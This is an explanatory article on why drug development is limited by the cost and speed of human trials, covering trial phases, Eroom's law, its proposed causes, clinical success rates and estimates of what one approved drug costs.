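# Drug development as a search limited by slow and costly human trials

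## How a drug is tested and what limits the search

Drug development means finding a substance that treats a disease and then gathering enough evidence, first in the laboratory and later in people, for a government to allow its sale. Most substances that enter the process never reach the market. The tools for finding new ones have improved enormously since 1950, but the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between then and 2010, as Scannell recounts in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. One possible explanation is that drug makers always had enough substances to try, and the slow and costly part is finding out which ones help patients.

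### From target to approval

Development usually starts from a target, which is a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that the drug is meant to act on. Statins, the common cholesterol medicines, block their target, an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol. Once researchers have a target, they look for something that acts on it. A candidate is a molecule, antibody or vaccine that someone proposes as a treatment and that no regulator has yet approved.

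Preclinical tests come before any person takes the candidate. Researchers use computer models and lab dishes to measure how well it acts on the target, then give it to animals to see how it affects the whole body and what dose causes harm. A candidate is easy to change at this stage. A chemist who finds that a molecule breaks down too fast can swap a few atoms and test the new version within weeks. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US health department, puts the average length of this stage at 31.2 months. *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, a post on the biology blog Owl Posting, gives four to seven years. The estimates may differ partly because the start of preclinical work can be defined in different ways.

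Before testing a candidate drug in people in the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains animal results, manufacturing details, trial plans and any earlier human data, according to *Step 3*, a public FDA guide to clinical research. The agency has 30 days to review the application and can put the trial on hold if the risk to volunteers is unreasonable, though it rarely does.

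Three phases of human trials follow. In Phase I, researchers give the candidate to a small group, usually healthy volunteers but patients in the case of cancer drugs, to learn how much the body tolerates and what the side effects are. In Phase II, they give it to people with the disease to look for the first evidence of benefit and collect more safety data. These trials are usually too small to establish whether the drug works, so in Phase III researchers typically split patients at random between the candidate and a placebo or an existing treatment, then compare the groups. Phase III trials need many patients because most drugs help only somewhat and patients get better or worse for many other reasons, which makes the drug's effect hard to tell from chance.

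| Stage | People per trial, typical (FDA) | People per trial, average (Sertkaya and Berger) | Length of stage, average (Sertkaya and Berger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | none | none | 31.2 months |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | 51 | 27.8 months |
| Phase II | up to several hundred | 235 | 34.0 months |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | 630 | 38.0 months |
| Regulatory review | none | none | 16.2 months |

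The lengths are for whole stages, and a stage often includes more than one trial. Companies run about six trials on average across the three phases for each new drug application. The review time includes the months a company spends answering the agency's questions.

Every trial has an endpoint, the outcome that researchers measure to decide whether the drug works. Patients take statins to avoid heart attacks, but a trial may have to follow thousands of people for years before enough heart attacks occur to compare the groups. Blood cholesterol falls within weeks, so it can serve as a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Schiller (2025), a former senior FDA official, told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Lowell Schiller, JD* that since 1992 the agency has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate "reasonably likely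 to predict" clinical benefit, provided the company runs a further study afterwards. The agency has approved more than 300 drugs this way. By December 2021, half of these approvals had become ordinary ones, after a median of 3.2 years. Surrogates therefore save considerable time, but for the other half of the approvals the benefit to patients was still unconfirmed at that date.

Finally, the company submits its results to the FDA for review. The agency long expected, as a rule, two large controlled trials. In February 2026, two of its top officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the default would become one such trial plus supporting evidence from sources such as animal studies or related drugs. Draft guidance followed in June. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating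 Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, interpreted it as accepting a single trial in more circumstances.

### What a trial can and cannot change

Once Phase I begins, the company can no longer change the molecule, though it can still adjust the dose, the choice of patients and the design of the trials, as the blog Owl Posting points out. The animal results and manufacturing data describe one particular substance, and moving even a few atoms creates a new candidate that needs its own results and data. Even the permitted changes are expensive. The blog estimates that excluding one group of patients from a planned Phase III trial costs $150,000 to $300,000 and takes at least three to six months.

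A human trial cannot improve the drug it tests, but researchers can use the results to improve the next one. Teslo argues in *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the usual picture of trials as a filter at the end of research misses this. Her example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells from a cancer patient, engineer them to recognise a protein on the cancer cells, and put them back. The first versions, which reached patients in the mid-2000s, had killed tumour cells very effectively in the laboratory but did not last long in patients. Researchers tracked the cells in the blood of small groups, usually fewer than ten people, concluded that the design lacked one of the signals an immune cell needs to stay active, and added it. In a study published in 2011, the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold in the body and lasted for months. The FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy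 in 2017.

No trial repaired a candidate here. The learning happened between candidates, and it depended on getting results from patients quickly.

### When testing is the limit

A search is evaluation-bound when its progress depends on how fast, cheaply and accurately people can score candidates on the outcome that counts, and not on how fast they can propose them. For drugs this comes down to a small piece of arithmetic. Let *B* be the budget for human trials, *c* the average cost of testing one candidate in people (including those that drop out early), and *p* the share of tested candidates that win approval. Then

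approvals = (*B* ÷ *c*) × *p*

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the budget is $10 billion, each candidate costs $100 million to test, and one in ten succeeds. The budget then pays for 100 tests, which yield 10 approvals. If better software raises the number of candidates waiting for a trial from 1,000 to 10,000, the budget still pays for 100 tests, and there are still 10 approvals if one in ten still succeeds. Doubling the success rate, *p*, or halving the cost per test, *c*, would give 20.

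The formula assumes that there are enough candidates to spend the whole budget on. If only 50 were ready, half the budget would go unspent, each extra candidate would add a tenth of an approval, and the supply of candidates would limit the search. The drug industry does not usually seem to be in that situation. Scannell notes that around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials as of 2018, and that they were chosen with laboratory models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

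A larger pool can still help indirectly, because it gives the company more candidates to choose from. How much it helps depends on the predictive validity of the tests before the trial, which is the correlation between a candidate's score on those tests and its result in patients. If the tests were worthless, the company would be picking its 100 candidates at random, and *p* would stay at one in ten however large the pool. If they were perfect, the original pool of 1,000 would already be enough, since it contains 100 good candidates and the budget covers testing exactly 100 in patients. Real tests fall between these extremes, so a larger pool allows a stricter choice and raises *p* somewhat.

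The correlation between a preclinical test's results and a drug's effects in people is hard to observe, because only candidates that pass all the earlier tests are tried in people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) treats drug research as a chain of imperfect tests, in which researchers check each test's results only against those of the next. A laboratory screen can look excellent because the compounds it picks do well in mice, even if success in mice does little to predict success in people.

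*B* covers human trials, but companies also pay for discovery and preclinical work, and cheaper discovery would free some of that money for trials. Sertkaya and Berger attribute about 40% of the full cost of a new drug to the work before human trials, once they count failures and the cost of tying up capital. If that work became free and nothing else changed, the same total spending would buy at most about two-thirds more approvals, which is worth having but small compared with a hundredfold decline. The 40% figure is shaky because no published data exist on preclinical cost per candidate, and Sertkaya and Berger instead borrowed a ratio from an earlier study that relied on figures from anonymous companies.

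### How many rounds fit into twenty years

Time limits the search as well as money. Suppose a human trial takes six years from the first dose to a clear answer, and researchers wait for that answer before they design the next candidate. They can then complete only three rounds in twenty years. A company with unlimited funds could test a thousand candidates in each round, but it would still have only three chances to use what it had learned.

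Six years is, if anything, a low estimate. The averages from Sertkaya and Berger, with each phase starting slightly before the previous one ends, give a little under six years from the first human dose to the application for approval. Schiller gives an average of nine. Brian O'Dwyer, an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, reports in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) that clinical development took 10 years from end to end in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, a pace that allows two successive rounds in twenty years.

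Some of this time yields no new information about the drug. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, by O'Dwyer's account, and the gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Better management could presumably recover some of that time. The time a disease takes to get better or worse is harder to shorten. The CAR-T researchers had an early measure of whether their treatment was working, because the engineered cells peaked in the blood about four weeks after infusion and a simple test could count them. Researchers testing a drug to slow dementia have no comparable measure.

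The same constraint applies to AI systems whose proposals have to be tested in the real world. A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn the result of each game immediately. A program that designs drugs gets results from patients only years later and for a handful of candidates, which limits how far it can optimize for helping them. It can optimize much further for a substitute that is quick to compute, such as predicted binding to the target, but the resulting candidates will bind well and may not help patients. Scannell, writing before the current generation of AI models, expected only a modest near-term effect on the industry's productivity, because AI had advanced most in areas that were rarely the slow step. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, estimated that changes in clinical success rates matter more than any other improvement.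 This gives some reason for optimism, because an AI system that got better at choosing which compound to take forward would raise those rates.

### Four explanations for the decline

The arithmetic holds whatever caused approvals per dollar to fall, so it cannot identify the cause. The four main possible explanations affect different terms in the calculation.

Human trials may cost too much and take too long. If so, *c* is the problem, and cheaper trials should produce more drugs even if researchers get no better at choosing what to test. Teslo, who co-founded a project to increase the number and speed of trials, thinks much of the burden is avoidable. Early CAR-T studies often had to meet the manufacturing standards for mass-produced medicines, which could cost millions for a handful of patients. Australia allows more flexible manufacturing for small trials.

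Alternatively, the problem may be earlier, in laboratory and animal tests that poorly predict what will happen in patients. Most of the money for trials then goes to candidates that were never going to work. Scannell and Bosley favour this explanation and suggest that the main constraint may be how quickly researchers create valid models of disease. If they are right, *p* should rise wherever the tests before the trial improve, even if the trials stay the same.

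Regulation and incentives could also be responsible. A regulator may ask for more evidence than the decision needs, which raises *c*, and companies may have good commercial reasons not to raise *p*. Owl Posting describes a drug company as maximizing the expected value of its portfolio, which is the chance of success times the resulting sales, minus the cost, summed over all its candidates. Restricting a drug to the patients most likely to benefit can improve its chances but lower that sum by shrinking the market. Patents protect a new molecule well, but competitors benefit from a better disease model as soon as the first drug found with it is publicly shown to work. Scannell concludes that private investors put too much into new chemistry and too little into tests that would show whether the chemistry helps.

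The last possibility is that earlier generations took the easy opportunities. This is more plausible for diseases than for compounds or targets. The diseases that still lack good drugs may be the ones that are hard to treat with drugs, in which case *p* would stay low even with excellent tests and cheap trials. The number of compounds chemists could make is practically unlimited, and Scannell thinks plenty of unused targets remain.

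These explanations are hard to separate because each can cause another. When a good drug loses its patent, it becomes cheap but works as well as before, and generic drugs now fill over 90% of US prescriptions. A new drug in the same field has to beat them, which requires larger trials and offers smaller returns, so companies move to diseases where the laboratory models are poor. In Scannell's account, past success thus weakened both incentives and prediction. The explanations are easier to separate when one factor changed while the others stayed roughly the same, as when a company changed how it chose its targets but kept running the same kind of trial.

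## Eroom's law: drug approvals per dollar since 1950

Jack Scannell and colleagues named the fall in drug approvals per dollar "Eroom's law" in their 2012 paper *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. Eroom is Moore spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, even though some of the tools of drug research, such as DNA sequencing, improved at least as fast as computer chips. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarised the paper as part of a debate over whether research in general yields less and less for the same effort.

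### What the 2012 paper measured

Scannell and colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved in a year by the amount drug and biotechnology companies spent on research that year, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. They counted FDA approvals of new molecular entities, whose active ingredient the agency has never approved before, and new biologics, which are drugs made in living cells, such as antibodies. They did not count new doses or generic copies of old drugs. The spending figure includes money that companies lost on failed candidates, but not research that governments and charities funded.

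Halving every nine years for sixty years means about 6.7 halvings, which is consistent with a hundredfold fall. The total is sensitive to the halving time, since halving every ten years would give a 64-fold fall and halving every eight years a 181-fold fall. The 2012 paper reported a fall of about 80-fold, so "hundredfold" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Nearly all of the fall in approvals per dollar comes from increased spending. The FDA approved between 20 and 30 new drugs in most years until about 2010, according to Scannell. Pharmaceutical Executive reports that Bernard Munos, an adviser at the drug company Eli Lilly whose data the 2012 paper used, counted 1,222 new drugs from 1950 to 2008, or about 21 a year. If the number of drugs hardly changed while approvals per dollar fell a hundredfold, real spending must have grown roughly a hundredfold, or about 8% a year. An explanation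 of Eroom's law therefore has to cover why companies came to spend so much more for about the same number of drugs.

The delay between spending and approval explains little of the decline. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity*, cite a delay of about five years. The 2012 paper also compared each year's approvals with spending five years earlier, and the decline remained. If spending grows by 8% a year, it was lower five years ago by a factor of about 1.5, so the correction raises every point on the curve by about half and leaves the slope unchanged. Even if the delay had lengthened from five years to ten over the period, that would explain a factor of only 1.5 in the hundredfold decline.

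### Four causes

Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview more than a decade later, Scannell still considered them broadly correct for the years up to 2010. He thought a good explanation had to account for a change that was both very large and gradual.

The "better than the Beatles" problem is named after an imaginary music market in which every new song has to beat the Beatles, the old Beatles records are free, and nobody tires of them. In the drug market, the old records are generics, which often cost about a tenth as much as the brand. Their share of US prescriptions has nearly tripled from about a third in 1994. Nearly all antibiotics date from before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants from before the early 1990s, and the cheap generic versions give companies little reason to return to either field.

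This cause acts gradually, since the catalogue of old drugs only grows, but it is hard to test. Where good generics exist, the shortage of new drugs can be attributed to them. For diseases without them, such as advanced Alzheimer's, Scannell says the disease itself is hard to treat or to model in the laboratory. Together, these two explanations would fit almost any pattern of failure. AIDS offers a partial test, because it was a new disease with no old drugs to beat. Progress was so rapid that by 1997 some writers were celebrating the return of a golden age.

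The "cautious regulator" problem is that drug agencies demand more evidence after each scandal and rarely relax the demand later. The main example is the US Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Companies already had to show the FDA that a drug was safe, and the amendment also required them to show, in well-controlled studies, that it worked.

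A single law could explain a drop in approvals per dollar in the 1960s, but regulation could explain a decline that lasted until 2010 only if requirements kept rising. Some of them loosened instead. The FDA has accepted surrogate endpoints for serious diseases since 1992, yet approvals per dollar kept falling for almost two decades. The agency's review also stops fewer drugs than one might expect. In 2025 it approved 46 new drugs, 39 of them without first sending the application back, according to its report *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). It also issued 19 letters declining to approve applications for 18 new drugs as they stood. If regulatory caution is expensive, most of the expense probably comes from the trials that companies run before they apply.

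Scannell told Lubroth that "cautious regulator" now seems an unfair name, because agencies reflect what the public expects of them. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried new substances on patients so freely that people today would be horrified. Few people would want to return to this practice, though it may have been a very productive way to find drugs.

"Throw money at it" was the paper's phrase for the habit of answering problems with more staff and bigger budgets. Companies could afford this because drug research earned unusually high returns from at least the 1960s until about 2000. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but research spending now exceeds profits. *Cancer medicines*, a paper on the economics of cancer drugs, quotes Scannell's explanation of why companies keep spending when the average return is poor. In that explanation, a few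 very big drugs earn a disproportionate share of the profits, and companies find it hard to quit while others are still succeeding.

Cancer research may be the clearest current case. High US drug prices have attracted so much money that many companies are pursuing the same few targets. Scannell suspects that this has raised failure rates and left the average company with poor returns, though he told Lubroth that he had seen no proper analysis. If he is right, approvals per dollar can fall even when drugs have not become harder to find, because, for example, ten companies spend money pursuing a discovery that three would have made.

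The last cause is the "basic research-brute force bias", the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and the screening of huge numbers of compounds raise the chance that a drug will work in people. The main evidence is that clinical success rates stayed flat for fifty years while these tools improved. Scannell also points to a change in method. In the 1960s the pharmacologist James Black and colleagues developed beta blockers, a class of heart medicine, by testing compounds on living tissue, probably beating guinea pig heart. They tested later drugs that reduce stomach acid partly in live animals, where they could measure the effect on acid, the drug's passage through the body and the side effects all at once. Each round was slow and covered few compounds. By the 1990s companies more often started with a single protein and looked for the compounds that bound to it most tightly.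 In the early years this often left them with compounds whose other faults chemists could no longer fix.

This is probably not the full explanation, because approvals per dollar were already falling in the 1950s and 1960s, when drug makers still used the older methods. Scannell has since shifted the emphasis from brute force itself to the declining predictive validity of the tests companies run at such scale.

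### The low-hanging fruit debate

The 2012 paper distinguished the Beatles problem from the low-hanging fruit explanation, which holds that earlier generations took the best and easiest opportunities. Under the Beatles problem, plenty of good opportunities may remain, but the drugs already discovered have made them less valuable.

Scannell and colleagues thought the low-hanging fruit explanation was overrated, because many compounds and targets were still untried and because discoveries tend to look easy once made. A writer in *Nature* was already speculating about an end to the search for new drugs in 1982, five years before the first statin reached the market.

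Recent approvals support the view that many untried mechanisms remain. Of the 46 new drugs the FDA approved in 2025, it classed 20 as first-in-class, meaning they work differently from existing treatments. Hume (2026), in *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far*, counted 23 new mechanisms among the 46 drugs approved by mid-October 2026. One of the drugs with a new mechanism, daraxonrasib, blocks RAS, a family of proteins that drives most pancreatic cancers and had been hard to target with conventional drugs. It doubled median survival in patients whose earlier treatment had failed.

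The low-hanging fruit explanation could still be true even if many targets remain unused, because those targets may be harder to turn into drugs. RAS fits this explanation rather well, since researchers knew it was important long before they could block it. The explanation depends on how much it costs to turn an unused target into a drug, which a count of unused targets does not measure.

Both sides think the remaining opportunities are worse than the old ones, and Scannell accepts that some of the remaining diseases may be impossible to treat well with drugs. They disagree about whether the opportunities are worse scientifically or commercially, and the answer has practical consequences. Paying much more for new antibiotics should produce them if cheap generics are what keeps companies out, but would mostly fund failures if the easy antibiotics have already been found.

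### Did the decline end?

The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell cites Ringel and colleagues (2020), who found that approvals per dollar then rose modestly. They linked the change partly to drugs for rare diseases. Many of these diseases have a simple genetic cause, so researchers can identify the patients who share it and build laboratory models that predict fairly well what will happen in those patients. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, where single genes matter less. The focus on rare diseases also reduced the number of eligible patients per new drug.

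*The endless frontier?*, a paper on the recent rise in productivity, mentions another hypothesis, that the new biology of the genomic era needed a long time to mature. This would explain why approvals lagged so far behind the tools. The hypothesis is hard to test from the trend, because almost any investment is consistent with almost any result if the delay is long enough.

Slower growth in spending also seems to have contributed to the turn. Schuhmacher and colleagues examined the accounts and approvals of 16 of the largest drug companies from 2001 to 2020. Research spending rose 56% from 2001–2005 to 2006–2010, but only 9% in the next five-year period and 12% in the one after that. The companies' approvals rose from about nine a year in the first decade to almost 16 in the second. Approvals per billion dollars therefore rose from about 0.14 in 2001–2010 to 0.17 in 2011–2020, an improvement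 of about a fifth before correcting for inflation. Both the additional approvals and the slower growth in spending contributed to this improvement. Spending growth slowed after returns had begun to fall, as one would expect if easily available money had been part of the problem.

These companies are only part of the industry, and the ratio probably makes them look more efficient than they are. They licensed 56 of their 251 drugs from others and acquired another 57 by buying companies before approval, so other firms had paid for some of the research. Their share of all FDA approvals fell from 76% in 2001 to 25% in 2020. If smaller companies take over the risky early work, large companies' efficiency figures can improve with no gain for the industry as a whole.

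*The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) analysed the finances of the 200 largest drug companies, along with new approvals and more than 80,000 clinical trials, from 2012 to 2023. It found that efficiency had stabilised recently but concluded that a lasting recovery was still out of reach, mainly because too many candidates failed late in development. Scannell similarly told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since 2010.

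Approvals themselves have done well. The FDA's main count for the past ten years, with the figure for 2026 so far, is as follows.

| Year | New drugs approved |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 22 |
| 2017 | 46 |
| 2018 | 59 |
| 2019 | 48 |
| 2020 | 53 |
| 2021 | 50 |
| 2022 | 37 |
| 2023 | 54 |
| 2024 | 50 |
| 2025 | 46 |
| 2026, to 24 November | 57 |

The 2026 total comes from Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), which tracks the FDA's own list. It was already the highest since the 2018 record, with five weeks of the year left at the time of the count.

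A high number of approvals in one year can partly reflect timing. Approvals also peaked in 1996, after a 1992 law let the FDA collect fees from companies, which paid for more reviewers and helped to clear a backlog. The agency now has a voucher programme that aims to cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. Faster review is good for patients, but it means the 2026 total may include some drugs that would otherwise have been approved in 2027.

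Worldwide research spending by drug and biotechnology companies also rose, from $108 billion in 2006 to $141 billion in 2015, according to *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, and forecasters then expected it to reach $160 billion by 2020. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* puts the current cost at more than $3.5 billion per new drug. At $3.5 billion each, the 57 drugs of 2026 would have cost about $200 billion. If they cost more, efficiency fell even in a near-record year.

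The most plausible conclusion is that approvals per dollar stopped falling but did not begin a sustained recovery. That is still a considerable change. Between 1950 and 2010, the industry's real spending rose roughly a hundredfold while the number of drugs approved each year stayed about the same. If approvals have since doubled while the ratio stayed flat, real spending has also doubled, and the extra money has at least produced as many approvals per dollar as the earlier spending did.

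### What the measure leaves out

Every approval counts as one, whatever the drug does. The 2025 list includes Keytruda Qlex, a new injectable form of pembrolizumab, which was already the world's best-selling drug. It counts as new because it also contains an enzyme that the FDA had not approved before. Approval number 40 on the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) is a substance that helps doctors tell on a scan whether a brain tumour has returned. It treats nothing, but it counts as much as the cancer drug daraxonrasib, which is on the same list.

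Half of the new drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, which US law defines as those affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the country. A smaller market does not have to mean a smaller benefit, because a drug for a few hundred children with a fatal disorder may help each of them more than another blood pressure pill would help each of a million adults. But approvals per dollar would rise if companies moved from common diseases to rare ones with cheaper trials, even if the total benefit to health did not.

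A better measure would be the healthy years of life that new drugs add per dollar. Scannell considers this impossible to estimate precisely, because doctors take years or decades to learn how best to use a drug, and surgery and diagnosis change in the meantime. The benefits also vary enormously from product to product. The Covid-19 vaccines let billions of people return to normal life, while most new drugs improve only slightly on earlier ones. A few exceptional products could therefore reverse the trend in health gained per dollar without visibly changing the trend in approvals.

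Research spending is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on what companies can afford as well as on what research requires. The 16 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied spent 18% of their sales on research in 2001 to 2005 and 20% in 2016 to 2020. Sales and research budgets both grew by about 6% a year. If companies tend to spend around a fifth of sales on research, a rise in drug prices will increase research spending. Approvals per dollar will then fall, even if no step in the laboratory or clinic has become harder, unless the extra spending leads to more approvals.

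Financial returns on drug research held up for decades while approvals per dollar fell, because growing profits covered the rising cost of research. Returns began to decline only around 2000, and Scannell told Lubroth that in recent years they had probably dropped below what investors could expect elsewhere for similar risk. The new obesity and diabetes drugs may have raised them slightly since.

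Despite these faults, the measure is hard to dismiss for the period before 2010. To offset a hundredfold fall in approvals per dollar, the average new drug of 2010 would have to be about a hundred times as valuable as the average new drug of 1950, and the 1950s produced several important antibiotics and the first antipsychotics. The faults matter much more after 2010, because a shift towards rare diseases or a few years of restrained budgets could easily explain changes of 20% or so.

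### What the trend implies about testing

The earlier formula for approvals used the budget for human trials, *B*, the cost of testing one candidate in people, *c*, and the share of tested candidates that win approval, *p*. Eroom's law uses total research spending, which also includes discovery and preclinical work. With *R* for that total, the formula becomes

approvals ÷ *R* = (*B* ÷ *R*) × (*p* ÷ *c*)

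The left side fell a hundredfold, so the right side must have too. The share of spending that goes to trials, *B* ÷ *R*, cannot explain much of the fall. Sertkaya and Berger's estimate implies that trials take about 60% of spending today, so even if they took all of it in 1950, the share would have fallen by a factor of only 1.7. If *p* also stayed roughly flat, as the long-run success rates suggest, *c* must have risen about sixtyfold or more.

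This pattern is what one would expect of a search limited by how fast and cheaply candidates can be tested. Finding candidates became far cheaper, but the cost of testing each one in people rose so much that the savings were hardly visible in the total cost per approved drug. If a shortage of candidates had been the main limit, better tools for finding them should have produced more drugs per dollar.

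But we can't tell from the trend why *c* rose. Stricter rules, better existing drugs and companies with too much money would all raise the cost of testing a candidate, and only some of that cost produces useful evidence. Similarly, *p* may have stayed flat because better chemistry made candidates safer while the diseases became harder to treat and the laboratory models got worse, and these effects roughly cancelled out. In that case the new tools helped, and without them approvals per dollar would have fallen more than a hundredfold.

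The ratio also doesn't account for how long trials take. If every trial took twice as long at the same total cost, approvals per dollar would eventually return to their previous level.

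## Failure rates and trial costs, with IGF-1R cancer drugs as the example

The trend since 1950 combines the success rate of candidates, *p*, with the cost of testing each one, *c*. Researchers have also estimated *p* and *c* separately. Their estimates of *p* differ by a factor of two and their estimates of *c* by a factor of about four, largely because they count different things.

### Where candidates drop out

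The usual baseline for success rates comes from the trade association BIO, which used the commercial database Biomedtracker to follow 9,704 development programmes from 2011 to 2020. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) quote BIO's results in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* covers 2014 to 2023 and gives somewhat lower rates. In both the BIO and Norstella analyses, a drug succeeds in a phase if the company moves it on to the next one, so a promising drug that a company drops for lack of money counts as a failure.

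| Stage | Success rate, 2011–2020 | Success rate, 2014–2023 | Entries per approval, 2011–2020 | Entries per approval, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 47% | 12.7 | 15.0 |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 28% | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 55% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Regulatory review | 90.6% | 92% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Phase I to approval | 7.9% | 6.7% | | |

The last two columns give the number of candidates that must enter a stage for one to reach the market. In the earlier period, a candidate entering Phase II had a 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 15.1% chance of approval, so one approval required 1 ÷ 0.151 = 6.6 such candidates. Phase II removes the largest share because it is usually the first test of whether the drug helps patients.

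The biggest change is in Phase I, where the success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% now, according to Norstella. This may be partly because companies now use biomarkers, measurable signs such as the level of a protein in the blood, to see early that a drug lacks the desired effect. But success rates in Phases II and III fell too, and they should have risen if better early screening were the whole explanation. Norstella also points to harder diseases and crowded fields, and regards the decline as a sign that companies are taking on more ambitious science. That may be right, but success rates would also fall if companies were choosing worse candidates.

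The decline may have paused. Roland (2026) writes in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry were the same in 2025 as in 2024, although AI-enabled programmes at small companies did better in Phase I.

### Why the studies disagree

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, calculated overall success rates of both 6.9% and 13.8% from the same data, depending on how they treated missing trials. Their records covered more than 21,000 compounds in trials between 2000 and 2015. The usual phase-by-phase method calculates a success rate for each phase from the moves that appear in the records, then multiplies the rates. If a drug has Phase I and Phase III trials on record but no Phase II trial, this method treats it as never having moved from Phase I to Phase II, which lowers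 the Phase I rate. The other method follows each drug along its whole path and assumes that it passed any phase missing from the middle. This raised the Phase I rate from 38.8% to 66.4% and the Phase II rate from 38.2% to 58.3%, while the Phase III rate stayed at 59.0%.

The path method is better when records are incomplete, but it probably errs in the other direction, by overstating success rates. Researchers can infer an unrecorded success from a later trial, but if a candidate failed in its only trial and nobody recorded that trial, the failure is not counted. The method also counts drugs that skipped Phase II as having passed it.

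Estimates also differ because some count drugs and others count uses of drugs. Companies often test one cancer drug against many kinds of cancer. If it fails in four and wins approval for the fifth, the success rate is 20% per use and 100% per drug. Wong and colleagues found a success rate of 3.4% for cancer when they counted every use, and 11.4% when they counted only the main use of each drug. Cancer made up 42% of all the paths in their data, and excluding it raises the overall rate from 13.8% to 20.9%. Vaccines against infectious diseases had the highest success rate, at 33.4%.

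Schuhmacher and colleagues calculated success rates without dividing trials into phases. They counted the 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies had in trials between 2006 and 2022 and the 274 new drugs those companies got approved. The average company had a success rate of 14.3%. Dividing total approvals by total ingredients gives 13.1%, because several of the companies with the most candidates had below-average rates. This method works well for trials that merge two phases, but it counts a drug that entered Phase I in 2021 as a failure even though there was no time for it to be approved. It also counts 2006 approvals of drugs whose early trials took place before the study period, so the two errors partly cancel out.

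Some published success rates are for individual trials rather than for drugs. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials 2025* (2026) reports that 36% of industry trials completed in 2025 met their main goal, up from 33% in 2024. A drug has to get through several trials, and a company may drop it even if they all go well.

In the formula approvals = (*B* ÷ *c*) × *p*, the choice between a success rate per drug and one per use matters less than matching the rate to the cost. A success rate per drug has to go with the cost of testing that drug in all its uses, and a success rate per use with the cost of testing one use. Combining the 14% success rate per drug with the cost of testing a single use would make drug development look about twice as productive as it is.

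### Why candidates fail

Drug candidates fail most often because they do not work well enough. Arrowsmith and Miller counted failures in Phases II and III in 2011 and 2012. Among those with a known reason, 56% were due to lack of efficacy and 28% to safety problems. Most of the rest were due to commercial or strategic decisions.

Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, searched the literature since 1963 and attributed 77% of failures to biology, which includes efficacy, safety and how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug. They counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological, so the true biological share may be higher. Companies' stated reasons are also not entirely reliable. A company that abandons a drug with mediocre results can call this a strategic decision, which may be true if a competitor's drug has done slightly better.

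Filipova and colleagues conclude that animal tests predict poorly and that laboratories need methods based on human biology. Several of them work for groups that campaign against animal experiments or for companies that sell alternatives. The 77% figure doesn't establish this conclusion, because it counts every biological failure, whatever the animal tests had shown. A drug may also fail because the dose was too low or the trial enrolled the wrong patients.

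Since the 1960s, between 80% and 91% of drug candidates have failed in human trials, with the failure rate peaking in the 2000s and 2010s. The success rate fell from perhaps 20% to 9%, although the older and newer studies used different methods. If the success rate did halve and trials took a constant share of research spending, the cost of testing a candidate had to rise only about fiftyfold, rather than a hundredfold, to account for Eroom's law, the fall in drug approvals per dollar.

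### What one approved drug costs

An estimate of the cost of a new drug can include the money a company spends on the successful drug, the money spent on drugs that fail, and the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts spending on the successful drug at $172.7 million, from preclinical work to the studies after approval. Adding the failed drugs raises the estimate to $515.8 million, and adding the cost of capital raises it to $879.3 million. The last figure assumes a return of 11% a year above inflation, so a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as about three dollars.

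Whether to include the cost of capital depends on what the estimate is for. An investor deciding whether to fund a drug has to consider it, but no company could save that money and spend it on more trials. The best-known estimates all include the costs of both failures and capital.

| Estimate | Data | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues (2016) | Confidential records on 106 products from 10 large companies | not given | about $2.8 billion |
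| Wouters and colleagues (2020) | Public accounts for 63 approved drugs | $985 million | $1.34 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Negotiated contracts for thousands of trials | not given | $879 million |
| RAND (2025) | Cost of one patient in a trial for one month | $708 million | $1.3 billion |

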